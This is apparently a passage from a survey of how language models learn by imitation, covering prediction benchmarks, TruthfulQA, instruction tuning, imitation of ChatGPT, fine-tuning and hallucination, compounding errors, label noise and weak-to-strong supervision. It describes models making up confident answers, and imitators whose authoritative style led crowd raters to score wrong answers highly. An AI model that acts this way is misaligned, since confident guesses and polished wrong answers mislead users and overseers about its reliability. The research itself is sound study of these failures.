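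Different items were hard for people and for models. Item difficulty correlated at 0.15 between a model and the experts, and at 0.75 between two models. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench, so what they learn from the literature doesn't depend on reading it as people do. This fits the idea that the models combine weak evidence from far more papers than anyone could read. In the taxonomy above, combining evidence this way is closer to generalisation than to a vote, because no one in the training data had answered the question.

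Later tests ask for more than a choice between two abstracts, and their results are less favorable to the models:

| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench (2024) | Pick the real abstract from two | 81.4% correct | 63.4% correct |
| AI research ideas (2025) | Pick the idea that worked better from two | 64.4% correct | 48.9% correct |
| SciPredict (2026) | Predict a result in physics, chemistry or biology | 14–26% correct | About 20% correct |

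The second row comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). The human figure is for groups of five experts in language processing, who together spent over 45 minutes on each prediction. The test had only 45 pairs. The winning system also had extra training on past comparisons and could search for papers, so its lead doesn't show what pre-training alone can do.

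For the third row, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about studies published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The best of 15 models did slightly better than the experts, but the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

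On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence did track their accuracy. The BrainBench researchers measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it in words. Pre-training may therefore give a model usable probabilities that its statements about confidence don't reflect. But the two studies also used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

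The most recent test, *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested how well AI agents could rank laboratory experiments by their outcomes, for example chemical reactions by how much product they yielded. The agents had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations, but had to avoid the source papers. On a scale where random rankings average 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the thirteen agent setups scored between 0.227 and 0.478 on 100 tasks from published studies. These scores somewhat understate the agents' ability because the researchers chose most of the tasks partly because they proved difficult in pilot runs. On 16 further tasks with unpublished results, which no model could have memorised, twelve of the thirteen setups did significantly better than chance.

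GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored no higher at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it took nearly five times as long. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to simple assumptions that the agents share, such as that more of some property always gives more of the outcome. A vote among the agents wouldn't remove the errors these assumptions cause.

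### False beliefs that people share

A good predictor also learns what people get wrong. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. One is about what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood when it is likely in the training text and the training objective therefore encourages it.

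People answered 94% of the questions truthfully. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, and only when prompted to answer truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

In the running example, A is a popular myth and B is the truth. A small model that hasn't learned either answer may say something vague or irrelevant, and noncommittal answers counted as truthful. A larger model matches the real frequencies more closely, so it gives A half the time. Lowering the temperature, which removed random errors in chess, would make the model repeat the myth even more often.

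To check that the format wasn't confusing the larger models, Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better. However, they had dropped many draft questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the test unusually hard for that model. This doesn't directly explain why GPT-J also did worse than its smaller relative, although models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

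The trend did not last. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that their model Chinchilla got 43.6% on a multiple-choice version without worked examples, against 29.5% for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but had trained on more than four times as much text, and it predicted text better. Better prediction can therefore make a model either more or less truthful. The web contains both the mirror superstition and articles debunking it, and a model that predicts well has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of page. It may then treat a question in a neutral tone more like the start of a reference article than the start of a folk tale.

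High scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA no longer mean much. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner reported in 2025 that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in the answer options. An official version released afterwards has two options per question to remove those patterns.

GPT-3 answered more truthfully when prompted to do so, which shows that it had learned more than its usual answers reflected. Developers have to use the prompt or later training to make the model favor the correction over the myth.

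### Copying someone who is learning

The people who wrote the pre-training text went on learning after they wrote it. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can copy what such people know at a given time without acquiring their ability to learn more. Byrnes defines continual learning as a process that permanently changes a system's parameters, can build new concepts on earlier ones, and makes the system more competent the longer it runs.

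*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* illustrates the claim with a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games from their scores. Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict this program's moves as the program improves at the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the kinds of play in its training data, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it finds strategies absent from that data.

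With unlimited computation, an ideal imitator could consider every possible program and would eventually find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer is limited to its own fixed computation, so to continue the teacher's progress it would have to simulate millions of changes to another network's parameters without changing any of its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and then the learning no longer comes from imitation.

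Byrnes extends this to people with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain before it produces each token. A student would spend weeks on the same books but would retain each new concept. Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

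Several commenters on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, say that the model could write notes. It could work out what a matrix is, write down a clear explanation and read that explanation when it reaches eigenvectors. Each token it writes passes the result of a full computation back to the first layer, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the notes. Byrnes answers that notes are just another textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch every time it produces a token. This answer seems too strong, because some explanations take less work to understand than others, and training could teach a model to write the kind it reads most easily. Whether such notes could support a whole new field is an open question. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts, more modestly, that better notes and longer prompts will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

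Another reply is that the limit is real but comes from the transformer's design, not from imitation. In a single pass, a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D successive learning steps, however long its prompt is and whether its parameters came from imitation or from reward. A network that carries a large memory from one step to the next would not have the same limit. Byrnes has since said that the argument also covers reinforcement learning, which makes the word "imitation" in the title somewhat misleading.

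As a small counterexample, one commenter trained a network with such a memory to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. The algorithm only has to store how often it has tried each machine and what it won, which fits easily into the network's memory. So imitation can teach a sufficiently simple learning procedure. Byrnes' claim is more plausible for learners whose knowledge fills billions of parameters.

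Research on larger models trained to imitate a learning process has not settled whether they can keep improving past what they were shown. Another commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network imitates the training history of a reinforcement learning agent, and at first read one of its graphs as showing the imitator surpassing its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph included, and the commenter agreed. Byrnes suggests a cleaner test, which is to stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best performance and see whether the imitator keeps improving past that point.

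The argument concerns a frozen model, but developers don't have to keep models frozen. They can train a new model on what the old one worked out, or use methods such as Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the model's parameters. Byrnes would not count most of this as a refutation, because the learning then comes from the procedure that updates the parameters. A pre-trained model can therefore know more than any of the people who wrote its training text and still need some further process to extend that knowledge as they did.

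### Using web text as a judge

The same pages can also supply rewards. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues had a model write out some reasoning before predicting the next token of a passage. The model earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the real continuation and 0 otherwise. It had no written reasoning to copy, so this is non-imitative training with ordinary text as the answer key. Their 14-billion-parameter model became about as good at predicting tokens as a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the smaller model had already learned to reason, and the text consisted of competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the method could replace ordinary pre-training.

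Later versions change the score. *RLP* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it helps:

reward = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

Reasoning that raises the real token's probability from 30% to 60% gets a reward of 0.69, and reasoning that lowers it gets a negative reward. This scoring also gives the model credit for making the real token more likely when that token is still not its first choice. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a longer segment, and another model judges whether the prediction matches the real text in meaning.

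Rewarding a model for matching web text can make it worse at finding the truth than imitation does. In the running example, if the context gives no clue about which kind of writer produced the text, a model matches it most often by always predicting A, whereas an imitator would give the correct answer, B, 30% of the time. Reasoning helps when it lets the model work out what comes next, as in a mathematical derivation, but the model is still rewarded for predicting what the author wrote, even if it is wrong.

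## Instruction tuning on written demonstrations

Web text contains good answers to questions, but also quizzes and lists of unanswered questions, so a base model may respond to a question by writing another one. Instruction tuning trains it to answer. Developers add markers that show where each prompt and each answer begins, and they usually compute the loss only on the answer, so this stage doesn't train the model to write prompts.

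### Instructions for unfamiliar tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made their demonstrations from 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They wrote ten instructions for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of whether a review was positive. They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

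The researchers tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for new kinds of task by sorting the datasets into 12 clusters and testing a version of FLAN on each cluster after training it without that cluster. In one cluster, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The version tested on it had trained on no such data, and on no paraphrasing data either, because the two tasks are similar. FLAN beat GPT-3, which is larger, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. This count uses FLAN's best instruction for each dataset, chosen on separate development data.

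When Wei and colleagues trained the model on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, it did substantially worse on new tasks, so practice at many tasks doesn't explain the whole gain. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that involved finishing a sentence, which pre-training had already taught. It also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because the training tasks took up all their capacity.

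### A thousand examples

FLAN's datasets supplied up to 30,000 examples each. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 in total. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection. They kept highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped those written in the first person, so that the answers would all sound like a helpful assistant.

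Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. Their best evidence is that LIMA became much better at conversation after 30 example conversations were added to its training set, since so few could hardly teach a model to converse from nothing. The original 1,000 examples included no conversations, and LIMA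 failed on 15 of 42 turns. The version trained with the added conversations failed on only 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

If the hypothesis is right, the people who write demonstrations don't limit what the model can answer. LIMA could answer in the researchers' style on subjects they had never written about, because its knowledge came from everyone whose text was in the pre-training data. But the demonstrations would add no knowledge. The human comparisons can't establish this, because they measure which answer people prefer.

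### Tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correctness instead. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time.

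Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of models trained on different numbers of solutions. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. However, they acknowledge that the extra examples may have taught the model to apply reasoning it already had, and the hypothesis provides no way to distinguish that from learning to reason.

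Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the dispute over words with a quantity:

C(task at score δ | model) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task when it can use the model

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers search for short programs and report upper limits on it. They use the model to compress any text in the program. A token with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, so predictable text needs few bits.

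The three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, reached its best score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model.

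These results make the hypothesis a matter of degree. A program of a few hundred bytes can be enough to get most of a large model's performance, but getting the last few points, or using a smaller model, may take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the short programs as support for the hypothesis. But a program's length doesn't show whether it supplies format or substance, because a useful method of calculation can be as short as a note about layout.

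*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can also teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. In one simple case, Qwen3-8B never produced the film quotation until researchers fine-tuned it on the text.

### Imitating ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the tuned models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. The data came from conversations that users had posted online and from ChatGPT's answers in a research dataset.

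About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with known answers, the same kind of training brought little or no improvement in general knowledge, programming or mathematics, no matter how much imitation data the researchers added.

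They also trained models on narrower datasets. For one dataset, ChatGPT generated 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. For another, it summarised 200,000 passages from Reddit.

| Test | LLaMA size | Before tuning | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |
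| News summaries (word overlap) | 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| News summaries (word overlap) | 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at factual questions, while targeted imitation closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. The 6,000 examples almost certainly didn't contain most of the facts in the test. They more likely taught the model to retrieve facts it already knew and give them in the expected form, which would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

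The crowd workers missed the lack of progress because the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. ChatGPT, when asked again, used one 83% of the time. Imitation raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both answered a technical question with an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

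To notice this, a rater has to know the subject or look it up, and most crowd workers had little reason to spend that long on one comparison. The researchers had also removed programming prompts, which crowd workers couldn't judge reliably, and this excluded some of the questions on which the imitators were weak. The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge, though slightly more favorable to ChatGPT.

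Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the base models. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of pre-training data, so it could convey only a small part of what ChatGPT had learned. Starting from a larger base model improved the ratings and the test scores. Imitating ChatGPT's style still helped the models follow instructions better and write less toxic text.

The experiment shows that copying a stronger model's answers across a wide range of subjects doesn't transfer its abilities, at least at this scale. Imitation might still transfer them in other settings, and small models later gained much more in mathematics by copying the long written reasoning of stronger models.

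### Facts the model doesn't know

Copying a better-informed demonstrator may even teach a model to make things up, as John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture. In an example reported by the news site The Decoder, a training example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pre-training, this teaches it to say what it knows. Otherwise it teaches the model to name a film whether or not it knows the title. If the answer is instead "I don't know" and the model does know the title, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows. The annotator can't tell whether the model knows the title.

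Leo Gao had described the mismatch in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Let h stand for what the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A perfect imitator that cannot see h produces text with probability

p(text) = the sum over h of p(text | h) · p(h)

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. Suppose only people who know the answer now respond to the three-answer question, and the model assigns a 50% probability to A being right, 30% to B and 20% to C. These demonstrators never hedge, so the model answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, always with full confidence.

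Schulman used the mismatch to argue for training on reward, because a judge scores what the model itself says. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should answer only when p is above one half. Training on reward loses this advantage if the judge penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, because a guess then can't score worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training commonly does this.

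In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when demonstrations contain new facts. They used short questions about places, people and works, such as who founded a movement. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

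The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. With longer training it learned them all and began to get other questions wrong. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned)

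Accuracy is a percentage, and each bracket is a share of the whole training set. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered 56% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" removed most of the damage from long training. In a half-and-half mixture, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%, whereas overall accuracy under ordinary training fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. However, the model declined about two-fifths of the questions. At the early stopping point, it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% under ordinary training, but only 22% wrongly, compared with 57%.

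In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a model faces an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. This fits Schulman's account, in which demonstrations teach a model a habit for cases where it lacks knowledge.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to another cause for the loss of known facts. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught Qwen the countries of invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points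 and the codes by at most 4. If the model were only learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have done equal harm.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew steadily from 2 to 10 points as the researchers made the names more like those of real cities.

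This is strong evidence about why models lose facts, but it leaves much of Schulman's claim untested. The study counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right, whereas Schulman was also concerned with questions the model never knew the answer to. A habit of guessing could also spread more easily to real cities from realistic names than from codes.

Interference is easy to reduce. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy and added a KL penalty for moving away from it. This reduced the interference from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. Demonstrations can therefore add knowledge without destroying much existing knowledge, though the model doesn't learn from this when to admit ignorance.

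### Small errors in long answers

Stating a fact takes a few tokens, but writing a proof or a program can take thousands. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A mistake can do lasting harm because demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrator reached, so they include no examples of recovering from mistakes the demonstrator never made.

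Ross and Bagnell worked out the cost in 2010 for behaviour cloning, the usual name in robotics for imitation from recorded demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the bound as

demonstrator's score − imitator's score ≤ about R · H · ε

where H is the number of steps, R is the highest possible total score and ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the demonstrator reached. The imitator can go wrong at any of H steps, with probability ε each time, and lose up to R when it does. If every step is worth one point, R equals H and the bound grows with H².

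Suppose an imitator scores one point for each correct step, has an error rate of 0.1% per step, and scores nothing from its first error onwards. It loses about 5 points on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in one of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover at once, it would lose only one point per error, for an average loss of 0.1 points in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

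One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the imitator act and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. If a single mistake does little harm, total error then grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically. DAgger is still imitative, but the demonstrator must stay available throughout training.

Foster and colleagues prove that plain imitation can also avoid quadratic growth if it uses the cross-entropy loss. The older analysis holds the error rate fixed as tasks get longer. But a language model uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer demonstration gives it more evidence about the same rule. With the same number of demonstrations, each ten times as long, the error rate might fall from 1% to 0.1%. The model would then get through 1,000 steps without a slip 37% of the time, as it did with 100. For a demonstrator who always makes the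 same choice in the same situation, the new bound is

demonstrator's score − imitator's score ≤ about R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different rules the model could represent. The length H has disappeared. If only a correct final answer counts, R is 1 and longer tasks need no more demonstrations. If every step earns a point, the gap grows in proportion to H.

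In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the performance gap between the imitators and their demonstrators did not grow as the tasks got longer. Simple tests on text generation gave broadly similar results.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's rule exactly, which a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters probably can't do for ChatGPT. Demonstrators who choose at random are also harder to imitate. Foster and colleagues show that with such demonstrators, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step earns a point, but can be avoided if mistakes are recoverable. People who write answers vary their wording and methods. Their polished answers rarely include a mistake and its correction, so a model has little to copy after its own first mistake.

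## Training on human labels

A label is a short answer from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A model that predicts labels doesn't continue its own text, so mistakes can't build up within an answer as they can when a model imitates a long demonstration. The harder problem is what the model learns when some labels are wrong.

Developers use human labels in two ways. They can train a model to copy the labels, so that if people have marked comments as abusive or harmless, the model learns to label new comments the same way. They can also use labels to train a model to score outputs, as with a preference model.

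### Random and systematic errors

Suppose annotators label 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and 200 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, nothing in a sentence indicates whether its label is wrong. The model being trained, or student, then reaches its lowest average loss, 0.50, by giving the correct label a probability of 80% every time. A classifier normally outputs its most probable label, which has the same effect as a majority vote at low temperature. A student that has learned the rule instead of memorising the sentences can therefore be right almost every time, even though it agrees with only 80% of the labels.

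Now suppose the 200 wrong labels are on the 200 sentences that contain a negation, such as "not bad at all", because the annotators overlooked the word "not". A student that reads negations correctly still has a loss of at least 0.50, while one that ignores them, as the annotators did, can match every label and reduce its loss to 0. Training therefore favors learning the error as part of the rule, and the student ends up 80% accurate. More labels with the same error only make it easier to learn.

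Real labels usually contain both systematic and random errors. If annotators label 1,000 sentences and mislabel 100 that contain negations and another 100 at random, the student can remove the random errors but not the systematic ones, and it reaches 90% accuracy.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random error in training labels image classifiers tolerate. For each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, they added up to 100 randomly labelled ones. With 100, about 11% of the labels were right, against 10% by chance, yet a four-layer network classified 91% of new digits correctly. On photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels for each correct one, a larger network reached 85%.

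With more noise, training needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits: 2,000 when each came with ten random labels, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The researchers also skewed the errors so that, for instance, a 4 might often be labeled 9. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. However, the errors never depended on anything in the image except the digit. The experiment therefore didn't test errors like the one with negations, which would also arise if an annotator misread only the 4s with a closed top.

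### A small model labelling for a larger one

Labels on questions that people answer badly are difficult to study because there may be no correct answers to compare them with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human labelers. Their base models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest.

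For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the labeller and the ceiling, or 67%. A student that copies the labeller exactly, including its errors, recovers nothing. The measure depends on the ceiling, so the same student would have recovered only 50% if the ceiling had been 100%.

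The students nearly always beat their labellers, but the size of the gain varied widely:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20% with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest labellers, over 40% with labellers close to the student's size | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling for the next |
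| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred | About 10%, rarely over 20% | First fine-tuning on the text of the answers, without labels |

In chess, some students with very weak labellers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so the labels had done harm.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its labeller:

loss = (1 − α) · (cross-entropy with the labeller's prediction) + α · (cross-entropy with the student's own verdict)

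In effect, the student trains on a mixture of the labeller's answer and its own verdict, which is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The verdict's weight, α, rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If α is 0.75, the labeller gives "yes" a probability of 20%, and the student's verdict is yes, the target becomes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100%, or 80%.

With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this loss raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 trained this way by a labeller at the level of GPT-2 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also sets the threshold for rounding so that half of each batch counts as yes, which suits data with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Burns and colleagues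 balanced their datasets this way, but real data often isn't balanced.

### How readily the student copies mistakes

Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained in the ordinary way on unlimited labels would imitate its labeller perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this in practice. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy on the preference data often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

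Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. To test how much a student's improvement over its labeller depended on how predictable the labeller's errors were, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. When the labeller used a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the wrong labels were equally numerous but random, the student was far more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random errors to a predictable labeller's answers, the student recovered roughly the labeller's original accuracy.

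They also made copying trivial by including the labeller's answer in every question. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to 4.6% with it.

This makes it risky to extend the main results to human labellers. A large model is unlikely to have learned the peculiar mistakes of a small one, but pre-training on web text teaches it a lot about the mistakes people make. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models may copy human errors much more easily than their student models copied a small model's errors.

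They also worry that the answers may already have been salient from pre-training. Simple science questions like those in their tests almost certainly appeared in the pre-training text. If so, the student might have learned from the labels only which task to perform, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for written demonstrations. Consistent with this explanation, the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning.

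To check whether the effect requires earlier exposure to the correct labels, the researchers tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the student's training labels. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling, so the effect doesn't require that exposure. But people are good at sorting pictures into everyday categories, so the check doesn't show whether the effect extends to knowledge that people lack.

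### Replications and later methods

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to label data for Llama 3 8B. The student beat the labeller on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is a weak test of the confidence loss because the original experiments had also found little benefit from it at roughly these model sizes. Having the student relabel its training data for a fresh copy of itself brought no consistent gain.

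Theories of why a student can beat its labeller usually give the student some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: the student can represent more than the labeller, its training penalises complicated fits more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the labeller's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that for students that learn by linear regression and similar methods, the labeller's accuracy can be a poor guide to the student's. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

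Bias in the labeller's training data can also prevent the student from outperforming the labeller. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a labeller may learn to rely on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a simplified version of this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They found that, with enough labels, the student always beats the labeller if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If they aren't, the student can fail to improve on the labeller, however many labels it gets. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results on several image benchmarks.

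In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a small Qwen model label pairs of chat answers for a model eight times its size (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 found methods that recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods use the student's own judgement to correct the labels. One, which recovered 78%, starts from the base model's preference between two answers and estimates how reliable the labeller is on examples of that kind. It then combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the base model gives answer X an 80% chance of being better, but a labeller who is right 60% of the time chooses Y. The corrected probability that X is better is

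(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help correct them again. This is only partly imitation, because the labels now come partly from the model itself.

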